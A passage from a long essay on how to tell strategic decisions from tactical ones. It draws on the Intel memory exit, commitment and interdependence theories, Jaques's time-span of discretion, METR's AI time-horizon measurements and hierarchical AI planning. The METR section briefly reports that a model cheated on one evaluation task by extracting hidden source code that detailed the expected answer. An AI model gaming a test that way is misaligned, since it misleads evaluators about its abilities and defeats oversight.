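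Anthony also assumed that computers would follow explicit rules, and concluded that they could not replace the judgement needed for management control. That inference does not hold for language models, which can draft a budget without a formula for the right one. So a decision made by software need not be structured, let alone belong to the lowest level.

### Strategies that nobody planned

Anthony's scheme assumes that strategy comes first and that the lower levels work within it. Mintzberg and Waters (1985) argued that the order is often different. They define strategy as a pattern in what an organisation does over time. A strategy is deliberate if leaders intended the pattern and emergent if it formed without that intention. They treat these as ends of a continuum, with most real strategies in between.

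Two of their intermediate types are close to what people who delegate usually want. In an umbrella strategy, leaders set broad limits and let others choose what to do within them. In a process strategy, leaders control things like hiring and organisation, and leave the content of the strategy to others. In both cases the leaders deliberately allow a strategy to emerge.

Christensen and Donovan (2008) describe emergent strategy as the cumulative effect of daily choices about priorities by middle managers, engineers, salespeople and financial staff. The people making these choices usually regard them as tactical. One example is the decision by Intel, the chip maker, to accept an order from Busicom, a second-tier Japanese calculator company, for a set of chips for a new machine. Intel's engineers reduced the design to four chips, one of which was the microprocessor. Intel at first sold Busicom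 the rights for $60,000 and later recovered them in return for lower prices. Nobody seems to have thought of the order as Intel's entry into the business that would later dominate the company.

### How Intel left the memory business

Robert Burgelman of Stanford studied how Intel moved from memory chips to microprocessors, beginning with the field study *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation* (1991). Intel introduced its dynamic random access memory (DRAM) chip in 1970 and became the first successful maker of semiconductor memory. By the end of the decade it had about a dozen competitors. Andy Grove, who later became Intel's chief executive, recalled that even then "Intel still stood for memories" (quoted by the business website Commoncog).

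Chip factories make many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Intel often had more orders than its factories could handle, so it adopted a rule that extra capacity went to the product with the highest profit margin per wafer.

Suppose a wafer of memory chips earned $1,000 more than it cost to make, and a wafer of processors earned $3,000 more. The planners would give the next free wafers to processors. Margins on memory fell because Japanese manufacturers were becoming very good at mass-producing it and buyers could easily swap one firm's chips for another's, while processors were still specialised products with high margins. Each time the planners applied the rule, a little more of Intel's capacity moved from memory to processors, without anyone having to ask whether Intel should remain a memory company.

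In 1981 Intel's revenue from processors and related chips overtook its revenue from memory. IBM chose an Intel processor for its first personal computer, which made the processor business more promising. According to Stanford GSB (1996), many of Intel's top managers still thought of it as a DRAM company after its share of the DRAM market had fallen to 2 or 3 percent. Research spending reflected that view, with Intel's best specialists in shrinking circuits working on memory and receiving heavy funding while its factories made fewer and fewer memory chips.

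At the end of 1984, Intel's leaders were still considering whether to leave the DRAM business, a decision that *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (Burgelman, 2005) presents to business students. They decided to leave in 1985, about four years after memory had stopped being the larger source of revenue. *Process Model of Strategic Business Exit* (Burgelman, 1996) describes the earlier shift as an internal redirection of resources and skills towards more viable businesses, and traces it through what managers at several levels did.

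### Whether the leaders had already chosen

One could reply that Intel's leaders made the strategic decision when they wrote the rule. They could have reserved some capacity for memory or changed the rule at any time. By choosing margin over market share, they had in effect told the planners to abandon any product that became a low-margin commodity.

That is partly right. The leaders did choose what kind of profit to pursue, and the planners never exceeded their authority. But when the leaders adopted the rule, they could not have known that memory would become the low-margin product, since that depended on what Japanese firms did later. Their heavy spending on improving memory is good evidence that they did not intend to leave the business, although the same research also helped Intel make better processors.

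The reply is stronger for the years after 1981, when anyone in senior management could see the revenue figures. They could have chosen to leave the rule alone or simply failed to decide, and reports of managers who still saw Intel as a memory company suggest that they mostly failed to decide. By 1985 the leaders had a real decision to make, but Intel's market share was so small that staying in the memory business would have been much harder than five years earlier.

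Burgelman and Grove later recommended this kind of internal competition, according to Stanford GSB. They thought companies should move resources towards thriving products and require managers to justify forgoing immediate profit for "strategic reasons". A company that adopts a margin rule on this advice is following something like a process strategy, because its leaders know the rule may determine which products it makes. Intel's leaders used much the same rule, apparently without realising this, so its effect on the company was emergent. Whether such a strategy is deliberate therefore depends on what the leaders understood, which an outsider can't tell from the rule.

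Intel is a single case, and people remember it because the company prospered. Burgelman also taught and wrote with Grove, who had reason to present the outcome favourably. A margin rule can also steer a company away from a promising business. Burgelman has suggested that concern about margins helped keep Intel from supplying chips for the iPhone, though he had not seen the company's calculations.

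Allocating factory space is management control by Anthony's definition, or even technical control when a formula does it. At Intel, it changed the company's purpose, a change Anthony reserved for strategic planning. His definitions still classify the individual decisions correctly, but it is wrong to assume that the objectives will stay the same as long as each decision stays within them.

Some companies deliberately use management control to look for new strategies. Simons (1991), in *Strategic Orientation and Top Management Attention to Control Systems*, studied 30 businesses in the American health care products industry. Their top managers left most control systems to staff, who reported only significant departures from the plan. But in 17 of the businesses, top managers picked one system, such as the profit plan or the sales budget for each brand, and regularly went through it with their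 subordinates, challenging the assumptions behind the numbers. Simons argues that these discussions are likely to produce new strategies. His evidence comes mainly from interviews with managers of large, profitable companies, so it doesn't show that the practice made them successful.

The difference between the two ways of using a control system mattered at Intel. The planners were following the rule, so a report that listed only departures from it would have shown nothing wrong. Regular discussion of how much capacity each product was getting could have led Intel's leaders to consider leaving the memory business years earlier.

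## Commitment and interdependence as marks of a strategic decision

By 1985, Intel's leaders could not easily win back the market share they had lost by following their margin rule. Some business writers call a decision strategic if it is this hard to undo. Others judge this by how many other choices depend on it. Under both views, it doesn't matter who decides or how much money the decision involves.

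### Choices that are hard to undo

Pankaj Ghemawat, a business professor, built a theory of strategy on commitment in a 1991 book of that name. He defined commitment as the tendency of a strategy to persist, and gave four causes. Lock-in comes from investments that a firm can't recover if it changes course. Lock-out is the permanent loss of an opportunity. IESE Insight's *Sunk costs and competitive advantage in the era of digital business* gives the example of Nokia, which invested in smartphones so late that it had shut itself out of the market. Lags are delays before a commitment takes full effect, and inertia is the ordinary tendency to carry on as before.

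According to the chapter summaries on the bookseller Booktopia's site, Ghemawat thought that a few choices account for most of a firm's commitment, and that managers should concentrate on those. A bakery can reverse a price increase within days, but it can't get back what it spent on a half-built factory.

In a review of Ghemawat's book, the economist Scherer (1992) found it stimulating but unconvincing because its case studies were "little more than anecdotes". Ghemawat credited Honda's success in motorcycles to a bold commitment in 1959 to build up marketing channels in the United States. Scherer replied that Yamaha, BMW and Triumph had made similar commitments with less success. This is a good objection to the claim that commitment explains why some firms outperform others. It is a much weaker objection to treating commitment as a mark of a strategic decision, because a failed investment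 can bind a firm as tightly as a successful one.

In *How to Tell Which Decisions Are Strategic* (2014), Shivakumar asks whether a decision changes a firm's commitments and whether it changes the firm's scope. Scope here means roughly which products the firm sells to which customers, whereas earlier it meant how much of the organisation a decision covers. The question about scope is useful because many binding decisions leave a firm's scope unchanged. A bakery that signs a new twenty-year lease on the building it already occupies has made a commitment, but it still sells the same bread to the same people.

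### Choices that guide other choices

Leiblein, Reuer and Zenger (2018), in *What Makes a Decision Strategic?*, look for interdependence instead. A decision can be interdependent with the firm's other current decisions, with the decisions of other actors such as rivals, and with later decisions. The bakery's plan to open its own shops has all three kinds of interdependence, because it affects whom the bakery hires now, how the supermarkets respond, and what the owners can afford in five years. In their *Special Issue Introduction*, the three scholars say that a strategic decision has at least one of these features and ideally more, and that a decision isn't strategic merely because it is important and senior leaders consider it.

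But knowing that two decisions depend on each other doesn't show which to make first. *A Formal Theory of Strategy* (2017), by Eric Van den Steen of Harvard Business School, deals with this by defining strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide (or force) other choices". A firm might force a rival's choice by building so much capacity that the rival delays its own expansion.

Van den Steen (2013), in an earlier version of the paper, describes a project in which several people each make one decision. The project earns money when a decision is right in itself, and more when two decisions fit together:

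Π = Σ αₖIₖ + Σ γₖₗIₖₗ

Π is the project's revenue, αₖ is the value of getting decision k right on its own, and γₖₗ is the value of making decisions k and l fit. Each I equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. People learn what would be right for their own decision and what would fit with it, but they don't see what the others choose. Before they act, a strategist can investigate some of the decisions at a cost and announce a few choices. The others follow an announcement only if it suits them. Van den Steen proves that the best announcement is exactly a strategy by his definition.

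Suppose three managers at a large bakery separately choose the bread, the oven and the vehicles. Fresh bread would earn $100,000 a year more than packaged bread, whatever the equipment. Fresh bread suits a deck oven and several small vans, while packaged bread suits a tunnel oven and one lorry. An oven that suits the bread adds $30,000 a year, and so do vehicles that suit it. The tunnel oven and the lorry each save $10,000 a year in running costs.

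The bread manager will choose fresh bread in any case, because even if the bakery already had the wrong oven and vehicles for it, switching to packaged bread would gain $60,000 and lose $100,000. But the oven manager doesn't know which bread is coming. If she thinks both equally likely, the tunnel oven is worth $25,000 to her on average (the $10,000 saving plus half of $30,000) and the deck oven only $15,000, so she buys the tunnel oven. The vehicle manager buys the lorry for the same reason.

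| What the owners settle in advance | Oven | Vehicles | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Tunnel | Lorry | $120,000 |
| The oven | Deck | Lorry | $140,000 |
| The oven and the vehicles | Deck | Vans | $160,000 |
| The bread | Deck | Vans | $160,000 |

The owners can get the best result by settling two decisions or by settling only the choice of bread. The strategy is the smallest set of decisions that achieves this, so here it is the choice of bread. That may also be the cheapest of the three decisions, since a recipe costs almost nothing and an oven can be very expensive.

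The $100,000 matters because it keeps the choice of bread fixed. If fresh bread earned only $10,000 more than packaged bread, the bakery would do better with packaged bread and the cheaper equipment, and the equipment would determine the choice of bread. But a large sum is not enough to make a decision strategic. Van den Steen's example is an airline's contracts to fix the price of its fuel, which can determine whether it has a good or bad year. They usually aren't strategic, because the airline doesn't choose its routes or customers to suit them.

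Managers get no guidance from obvious choices either. They already expect to "maximise shareholder value", but they can learn a great deal from a decision *not* to enter an attractive market.

### The brewery and the map

Van den Steen and Ghemawat disagree about whether irreversibility makes a decision strategic. Around 1985 the American brewer Coors was considering a large brewery on the East Coast, which made sense only if the company meant to sell beer nationally. Building the brewery was the harder decision to reverse, but Van den Steen argues that the strategic decision was where to sell, because that should have determined whether to build. In his model, irreversibility makes strategy more valuable, since nobody can correct a bad fit later. It also makes the decisions that should guide the irreversible one more strategic, but not the irreversible decision itself.

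He does find that a decision's persistence matters. If the bread manager might return to packaged loaves next month, the oven manager has little reason to buy an oven to bake fresh ones.

Van den Steen better explains which decision to make first. Ghemawat's criterion is still useful to a board that delegates, because a manager could sign the contract to build a brewery before anybody had decided where to sell. The board would then have formally kept the strategic decision about where to sell, but the brewery would be in the wrong place. The board would be wise to reserve both decisions for itself.

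### Three hard cases

A large purchase can be easy to reverse. Suppose a delivery firm spends $40 million replacing its old vans with new ones of the same type, which it could resell within weeks at a small loss. The purchase is not strategic by Ghemawat's criterion, since the firm commits only the resale loss. It is not strategic by Van den Steen's either if the drivers, routes and depots stay the same. Many boards would insist on approving the purchase, perhaps rightly, but their reason would be the risk of fraud or waste.

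An exclusivity clause can be binding even when the deal is small. A salesman at the bakery wins a café's order worth $5,000 a year by promising not to supply any other café in the city for ten years. This is clearly lock-out by Ghemawat's criterion. It also meets Shivakumar's criterion, because it changes both commitments and scope, and that of Leiblein and colleagues, because it affects other actors and later periods. In Van den Steen's model, the clause is much like the brewery. The strategic question was whether to sell to cafés at all, and the answer should have guided the salesman. Once he signs, though, the clause constrains every later strategy.

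The hardest case is a file format. A junior engineer needs to store customer records and picks a format because she already knows it. That day, she could change it in an hour. Two years later, forty other programs read those files, and changing the format would take months. By Ghemawat's criterion, the choice is trivial at first and strategic later, although nobody has decided anything new about the format. By the other two definitions, it was strategic from the beginning if people could have expected other programs to depend on it. Van den Steen says that a technical choice deep inside a product isn't strategic just because the product's success depends on it. The format differs from such a choice because many other engineers have to fit their work to it.

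Rank doesn't appear in any of these definitions, but it can affect whether anyone follows a strategy. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) reports Van den Steen's later result that announcements guide people better when the strategist controls the decisions announced, because people otherwise doubt that anyone will keep to them. Gans then models an AI system as the strategist and finds that a more credible strategist needs less formal control. The model is a thought experiment that assumes what AI would be good at, so it isn't evidence about existing systems. But if the logic is right, a firm's staff may arrange their work around an AI adviser's recommendations even if the firm gives the AI no formal authority.

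### Degrees, hindsight and accumulation

Almost every decision affects some other decision a little, so interdependence also seems to lack a natural cut-off. Leiblein and colleagues can answer that a decision with all three kinds of interdependence has a stronger claim to be strategic than a decision with one, but that ranks decisions and doesn't set a cut-off. Ghemawat can answer that the cut-off rarely matters if a few choices account for most of the commitment, though Scherer's complaint about the evidence applies here too.

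Van den Steen accepts that decisions can be more or less strategic, and he measures this by the probability that the best strategy would involve investigating or announcing the decision. Yet in any particular case the smallest set is a definite list. At the bakery, the choice of bread guides the choice of oven only if a good match is worth more than $10,000 a year. So the model puts a sharp boundary on a continuous quantity, much as epistemicists say there is a sharp boundary between heaps and non-heaps. Managers would rarely have figures good enough to find the model's boundary. The list can also be short. In one example with a thousand interacting decisions, settling six or seven is usually enough to get the best result.

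People also often discover these links only afterwards. Ghemawat claimed that managers can spot commitments in advance, which is plausible for a contract clause but much less so for the file format. The objection is serious for Van den Steen, because his strategist knows from the start how strongly each pair of decisions interacts and lacks only the right answers. Nobody at the software company knew that forty programs would come to depend on one file. Van den Steen could reply that firms should judge by the links they expect, but they would still miss some. Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony's classification, which Leiblein and colleagues describe, allows for such misses by calling a single choice "hidden" if it is strategic but nobody labels it so.

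They call repeated choices of this sort "process-driven", which aptly describes the orders that led to the loss of the factory's second supplier. The purchasing software could have reversed any one of those orders the next day, so none of them would have counted as strategic by Ghemawat's criterion. He could say that the pattern of orders was the lasting commitment, but then somebody would have to apply his criterion to the running total.

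Van den Steen's definition identifies the software's original instruction as strategic, because that one choice guided every order. He says that what a strategy needs to specify depends on what its audience knows. "Lowest cost" would be nearly as empty as "maximise shareholder value" to an experienced human buyer, who already knows that a factory needs a second source, but the software had no other information about the firm's aims. His model gives little guidance on when to review the instruction, because it mostly leaves out strategies that people revise as they learn.

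### Whether every level makes strategy

Roger Martin, a former dean of the University of Toronto's business school, thinks it is a mistake to look for a line. In *The Execution Trap*, Martin (2010) rejects the idea that top managers choose a strategy and everyone else executes it. He once shadowed a bank teller named Mary, who sorted her customers into those who wanted speed, those who wanted financial advice and those who wanted a chat. She kept her own card files for the advice, and none of this was in her manual. Martin concludes that people at every level make choices under constraints and uncertainty, so there is no level at which strategy stops and execution begins. He adds that the distinction does harm because it lets managers blame a bad strategy on the people who carried it out.

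One reader answered Martin online that strategy is plotting the course and execution is steering the ship. May (2017), in *Strategy versus Execution*, sided with Martin and asked what the captain is doing when the wind shifts and he picks a new course. The answer depends on how much the new course changes other people's plans. The buyers and dockers waiting at the port need to change very little if he sails around the storm and still arrives there, but they all have to change their plans if he heads for another port. The same captain may make both kinds of decision in one afternoon, as Clausewitz's general could.

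Martin has also defended his view with a survey by Paul Leinwand, Cesare Mainardi and Art Kleiner, which found that only 8 percent of leaders were good at both strategy and execution. In *Strategy and Execution Are the Same Thing*, he stresses their finding that leaders who are good at strategy are nearly always good at execution too. This is weak support, since two different skills can easily be correlated.

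Martin (2026), in *PTW/PI All-Stars Book Club*, still asks for a definition of execution that distinguishes it from strategy, because he thinks both consist of making choices under competition, uncertainty and constraints. One reader replied by distinguishing five meanings of "execution", including "enactment", which is doing what you already know you have to do. A teller who forgets to post a form, for example, has failed at enactment without making a choice. Another reader suggested replacing "execution" with "tactics", but Martin thought that reader had missed the point.

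That reader had a better case than Martin allows. Martin's own alternative is a "cascade" of choices, in which a chief executive decides to invest in retail banking, a division president decides to compete on service, and a branch manager works out what this means for hiring. Each choice sets limits for the ones below, which is close to what Van den Steen means by guiding. Martin is right that tellers make choices, and he has a good argument against managers who treat them as machines, but it doesn't show that all choices guide others equally.

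Mary's scheme guided her conversations all day, so it was strategic within her job, much as Rumpf said of the skirmisher. It guided nobody else because she never told her manager about it. If the bank had adopted it, the three types could have determined how branches hired tellers and what the computer systems recorded.

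## Time-span of discretion: levels measured by time

Almost everyone with a job makes choices that are not in a manual, as Mary the bank teller did. Elliott Jaques, a psychoanalyst who advised companies, thought he could measure the amount of choice in any job by time. His measure, the time-span of discretion, is the longest period for which someone works on their own judgement before the result falls due. Anthony had said only that strategic planning tends to have a longer horizon, whereas Jaques gave the exact time-spans at which one level of work ends and the next begins. His theory is therefore the clearest test of the time criterion, by which a decision is strategic if it has a longer horizon or takes longer to play out.

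### How Jaques took the measure

Jaques developed the technique while consulting for Glacier Metal, a British maker of metal parts that had recurring disputes over pay differentials. The firm set wages by job evaluation, in which analysts typically give each job points for things like skill and effort, then convert the total into money. Laner, Crossman and Baker report in *Measurement of Responsibility* (1969) that this worked well enough at Glacier in normal times but tended to fail in a crisis. Jaques devised a new method rather than revise the points system. Laner and colleagues then spent 18 months trying out his method in factories around San Francisco, with support from the U.S. Office of Naval Research.

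Jaques reasoned that every job has a prescribed part, which a manager can check against a rule, and a discretionary part, which nobody can measure directly. A worker using discretion is, by definition, working without the manager's intervention, so the length of time the manager goes without intervening should indicate how much discretion the worker has.

In the first version, from 1956, Jaques looked for the moment when a manager would notice slightly poor judgement. If a manager expects a clerk to check 30 to 35 invoices a day and the clerk slips to 28 or 29, the clerk is only 10 or 20 invoices behind after two weeks. The manager may just notice this, but may need another week or two to be sure, so the clerk's time-span is about four weeks.

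Finding these moments was laborious, so by 1964 Jaques was using target dates. An analyst asks the manager which tasks he gives a subordinate and when he expects each to be finished. The longest task sets the level of the job. Managers often say they have no date in mind, so the analyst asks whether ten years would be acceptable, which managers always reject, and whether a few hours would be enough. A manager who rejects a year as too long and a month as too short may discover that he had about six months in mind.

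A single task can determine a job's measured time-span. Jaques described a plant manager whose longest projects, such as extending the plant, ran for two, three and five years. Most of the job was running the plant, and Laner and colleagues found no task of that kind longer than a year and a half. An analyst who heard only about running the plant would therefore have measured the job's time-span at least 70 percent too low.

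### Where he put the breaks

Jaques claimed that work falls into distinct levels, or strata, which Gould (1985), in *Measuring Levels of Work in Academic Libraries*, describes roughly as follows:

| Stratum | Longest task | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One day to three months | Producing a set result, with a choice only of how |
| 2 | Three months to one year | Judging what each particular case needs |
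| 3 | One to two years | Designing the procedures that lower strata follow |
| 4 | Two to five years | Finding what is missing and departing from existing practice |
| 5 | Five to ten years | Redefining the field, as a managing director might |
| 6 | Ten to twenty years | Work found only in the largest organisations |
| 7 | Twenty years or more | The same, on a still larger scale |

According to Jaques, these breaks are real. People whose longest tasks take two weeks and two months do the same kind of work, but someone whose longest task takes four months does another kind. The reasoning, as Ivanov explains it in *Summary of Scientific Critiques of a General Theory of Managerial Hierarchy*, is that people's mental capability develops in separate steps and they build organisations with steps to match. A manager should therefore be exactly one stratum above his subordinates.

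The bottom break, at three months, separates shop-floor workers from their supervisors. It looks a little like the line between strategy and tactics, because people in Stratum 1 choose only how to reach a result, but few people would call a supervisor's work strategy. Even if all the breaks were real, a board would still have to decide which one separates the decisions it keeps from those it delegates.

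### The evidence from pay

Gould studied 37 jobs in the technical departments of four American university libraries, 17 professional and 20 nonprofessional. He asked the people in these jobs about their tasks and what they would consider fair pay. Then he interviewed their managers, usually several times, to get target dates. He could not establish a time-span for four of the professionals. Among the rest, time-span and fair pay had a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean that the two rose exactly in line.

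Other researchers obtained similar results. Gould cites several studies with correlations of about 0.9, including an early one by Roy Richardson, and Ivanov gives a range of 0.89 to 0.95. Christian, in *On Elliott Jaques's Detractors*, quotes the bibliographer Kenneth Craddock, who puts the average correlation at 0.89 and begs researchers to stop repeating the test.

Ivanov, Christian and Craddock all support the theory, and Gould's article, based on his doctoral research, recommends it to library managers. Laner and colleagues were more critical, pointing to graphs from Jaques's own collaborators in which people with the same time-span disagreed most about fair pay in the lowest jobs. Wage earners at Glacier refused to let the method replace collective bargaining over wages, or to let it replace job evaluation even as a trial. Laner and colleagues suspected that the wage earners wanted effort,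 qualifications and experience to count too.

Paul Goodman's early test also went against Jaques. Gould reasonably objects that Goodman tried to measure time-span with a single questionnaire question, when managers need several interviews to come up with a date. Craddock (2014), in *Requisite Organization Annotated Bibliography*, adds that Goodman withdrew his finding in 1973. A withdrawal would be important, but the claim needs confirmation from someone less committed to the theory.

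The pay studies make it likely that time-span rises with seniority, at least above the shop floor, but they don't show that work divides into distinct strata. If fair pay rose by $1,000 for every extra month of time-span, the two would be perfectly correlated and there would be no strata.

### The evidence for breaks

It would be good evidence of breaks if jobs clustered inside the strata, with few near the boundaries. It would also be good evidence if observers who didn't know the time-spans found that people on either side of a boundary worked in clearly different ways.

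Gould's libraries provide little of this. He found time-spans from two weeks to eighteen months and sorted the jobs into three strata. Six of the nonprofessional jobs fell in Stratum 2 along with some of the professional ones. This overlap between job grades counts against the libraries' grading more than against Jaques. The borderline jobs are a bigger problem for the theory, because Gould placed them by how abstract the work seemed in the interviews. Judging by his figures, three jobs had a time-span of exactly three months, and he put the two nonprofessional ones in Stratum 1 and the professional one in Stratum 2.

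His managers also answered in round numbers, such as three months, six months or a year. Firms plan by the quarter and the year, so target dates would probably cluster around several of Jaques's boundaries even if the work had no breaks between levels.

The same problem affects a pilot study of American officers. Worth and Brooks (1983), in *Application of Time Span Boundaries and Managerial Strata to Military Organizations*, interviewed Army and Coast Guard commanders at three levels, after learning the technique from Jaques. The most common answers for the longest task were two years for the commander of a brigade, one year for a battalion and three months for a company. These are the lower limits of Strata 4, 3 and 2. Worth and Brooks took this as support for the theory, but called for a much larger study. However, answers ranged from one to five years for both brigades and battalions,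 so the two levels were not clearly separate.

The longest tasks were an odd measure of rank. A company commander's longest task was usually managing a quarterly supply fund, and nearly everything else he did took two or three weeks. The officers said their main concerns were gunnery, fitness and readiness to fight.

Ivanov cites a second Army study, by Gillian Stamp in 1988, which reported further confirmation that levels of work are discontinuous. Her results may be sound, but they are not independent, because she was at Brunel University, where Jaques developed his theory, and according to Craddock she led work for the consulting group Jaques founded there.

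The most direct evidence comes from the British researcher John Isaac, who according to Ivanov worked separately from Jaques. Isaac gave more than 500 people the same problems and found that their results formed several clusters instead of one. In other experiments he fed people information faster and faster until they could no longer organise it, and he identified six levels of ability. If these results are right, mental ability may differ between people in steps. But Isaac tested how people solve puzzles, and his results don't show a break at three months or two years. He also recruited from both schools and universities for at least one experiment, and mixing such groups could by itself produce more than one cluster.

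### METR's time horizon

METR, which evaluates AI models, also ranks them by time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take an expert twelve hours, its horizon is twelve hours, whether the model spends ten minutes or three days on each one. The horizon also does not measure how long a model acts before anyone reviews its work.

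METR's testers estimate how long each task takes a human expert, have a model attempt the tasks, and fit a curve of its success rate against human time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the original paper. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later.

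Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the twelve hours literally, because the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's suite took people eight hours or more, and for many of the longest, METR's staff had to guess the human time (METR, 2026). On *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, METR warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable with the current tasks.

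Errors in the human times may also inflate the best models' results. METR estimated in March 2026 that correcting these errors could cut those models' 50% horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out anything from no change to 60 percent. In June, its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted cheating. METR reported that in one task the model had extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities that matter for AI research as getting harder to measure.

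A model's horizon varies by type of task. According to METR, horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 managed only about two minutes at making coffee in a real kitchen. In Jaques's theory a person has one level of capability across all fields, so there is no obvious way to assign a model to a stratum. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own use of AI, that even the software horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that models can handle.

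### Forty minutes and sixteen hours

Suppose a company asks a model to design and set up a database for its customer records. An engineer would need 16 hours, and the model finishes in 40 minutes, which is 24 times as fast.

The manager expects the result within the hour, so by Jaques's method the model's job falls below Stratum 1, which begins at one day. At this speed, the model would do three months of an engineer's work, or about 500 hours, in 21 hours, and a full year's work in three and a half days. A company that used clock time would class all of these jobs at the lowest level.

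Converting to human time, as METR does, seems the natural correction. But Jaques counted calendar time until a task was due, while METR counts hours of work, and the two differ even when no machine is involved:

| Task | Time until due | Human working time |
|---|---|---|
| Model sets up the database | 40 minutes | 16 hours |
| Engineer sets up the database | Two days | 16 hours |
| Buyer renews a contract that expires in a year | One year | 20 hours |

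Measuring by human working time wouldn't raise the model's level much anyway. Sixteen hours is two working days, and 66 hours, the top of the interval for Opus 4.6, is just over eight working days. Everything METR can measure reliably is therefore well within Stratum 1.

That isn't reassuring, because neither measure reflects what a person does in those hours. An engineer who spends two days copying old records into a new database makes few choices. If she spends the same two days designing the database, she may, like the junior engineer who picked a file format, determine how forty other programs will have to work.

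### Whether time was ever the mark

Jaques relied on time because longer tasks bring more obstacles, more information to deal with and more separate jobs to keep in order, and the person doing them has to bear uncertainty for longer. He used time as a proxy for complexity and uncertainty, which is often reasonable for people because they all work at roughly similar speeds.

Measuring the level of work by time can fail even for people. A technician who reads a thermometer every Monday for ten years has a ten-year task and almost no discretion. Jaques could answer that the readings are fully prescribed, but then he would be classifying the job by its discretion rather than its length. A short task can also involve great discretion, since a president may have less than an hour to decide whether to respond to a nuclear attack.

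War is a more serious difficulty. Worth and Brooks report that Jaques meant his boundaries for peacetime and expected time-spans to shrink in war, when operations move faster. A general's longest task might take three years in peace and three weeks in war. If time defines the level, war lowers him to the level of a shop-floor worker. If he is still doing a general's work, then his level depends on something else, which time-span tracked only at the peacetime pace. Jaques's talk of "compression" suggests the second answer. A fast AI model compresses work in the same way, but much further.

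A model might plan a chain of bakeries in 40 minutes, but builders would still need a year to put up the shops, the leases might run for twenty years, and rivals and customers could change their minds in the meantime. How far ahead a decision reaches therefore still matters, however quickly someone makes it, but much of its importance comes from commitment. A ten-year supply contract that the bakery can cancel in any month binds it far less than one it can't cancel, though both reach equally far ahead.

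Jaques's first version of the measure works better for fast systems than the second. The purchasing software that led a factory to lose its second supplier ordered goods due within days or weeks, so its time-span by target dates was very short. The first version, from 1956, measured how long slightly poor judgement could continue before the manager noticed. In this case, that was until the supplier closed its production line, which might have taken years. Laner and colleagues also preferred the first version, because it required analysts to look at all the tasks in a job instead of looking for the longest.

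Crossman proposed another measure, the total value of the resources a subordinate can commit before his manager checks how he is using them. If the software places orders worth $50,000 a day and the manager looks at the pattern once a month, the software can commit $1.5 million between checks. A faster system scores higher because it can commit more in that time. But a salesman's promise to supply only one café in the city for ten years would still score very low, because the order is worth just $5,000 a year.

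## When a plan can be divided into levels

Whether someone can settle the overall plan first and leave the details to somebody else depends on whether the details can spoil the plan. How long the task lasts, or how much money it commits between checks, doesn't show whether the details can do that. Researchers in AI planning, a field that builds programs to work out sequences of actions, have studied this question since the 1970s because their programs ran much faster when they could ignore details at the start.

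A planning program usually gets a description of the present situation, a goal and a list of possible actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action is possible, and effects. For example, a robot can push a box through a door only if the robot is next to the box and the door is open. Afterwards, the box is in another room. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to the goal.

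### Leaving details until later

Earl Sacerdoti's program ABSTRIPS (1974) planned a robot's actions in several passes. It gave each precondition a number for how critical it was, and on the first pass it ignored all but the most critical ones. Whether a doorway connects two rooms is highly critical, since the robot can't create a doorway. Whether the door is open matters less, because the robot can usually open it. The first pass might therefore produce the plan "push the box into the corridor, then into the storeroom", and a later pass would add an action to open the storeroom door. Planning researchers call adding such detail "refinement".

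In the first pass, the planner decides how the main actions combine to reach the goal, and in later passes it decides how to carry out each one, so the method comes close to settling the strategy before the tactics. But according to *An analysis of ABSTRIPS*, the method implicitly assumes that the details are independent of one another. When they aren't, planning in levels can make a planner perform worse. Suppose two doors are locked and the robot has a key that breaks after one use. Each lock looks like a detail, because the robot can open either door. But a route through both doors is impossible, and the program detects this only after it has chosen the route.

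Hierarchical task networks start from tasks instead of preconditions. A designer writes methods, each of which breaks a task into smaller ones, and the program applies them until only actions it can carry out directly remain. A bakery's method for "open a shop" might consist of renting premises, fitting an oven and hiring bakers. The designer determines the levels by writing the methods, and a method can still go wrong if its parts interfere. If the bakery hires first, it pays its bakers while they wait for the oven. The MIT computer scientist Howard Shrobe helped to develop a related framework, hierarchical problem networks, in which methods include tests that prevent their use until certain goals are met. A test could prevent hiring until the oven works, but the designer would have to foresee the problem.

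### What a division saves

In 1987 Richard Korf analysed how much work a planner saves by dividing a problem. Suppose a plan needs 12 steps and there are 3 choices at each step. A program that tries every path has to try 3¹², or 531,441. If the problem divides into three independent subproblems of 4 steps, each has 3⁴, or 81, paths, which makes 243 in all. The saving grows with the length of the plan, because each extra step triples the undivided search, while an extra four-step subproblem adds only 81 paths.

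The calculation assumes that no subproblem's solution spoils another's. If two of the three interact, the program has to solve them together as one 8-step problem, and the total rises to 6,642 paths. If all three interact, the total returns to 531,441. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* shows that, under suitable assumptions, planning in levels can make the search grow in proportion to the length of the solution instead of exponentially.

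A small version of Rubik's Cube, with two pieces along each edge, does not meet the assumption. Its goal divides naturally into subgoals, such as putting each piece in its place. But Korf (1985) observed that every known method of solving it had to disturb pieces already in place. To get around this, he had a program search for "macro-operators", fixed sequences of moves that it could treat as single actions. Such a sequence may displace finished pieces, but it puts them back by the end, so a program that plans with these sequences can achieve the subgoals one at a time.

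Solving the cube is therefore hard to divide if the unit is a single turn, but can be divided if the unit is a well-chosen sequence of turns. Earlier, the purchasing software's decisions counted as strategy or tactics depending on whether the unit was one order or a year's supply, and nothing about the business gave a reason to choose either unit. Korf's work suggests that one unit can be preferable to another because it keeps the parts of a problem from interfering with each other.

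### Plans that never need revising

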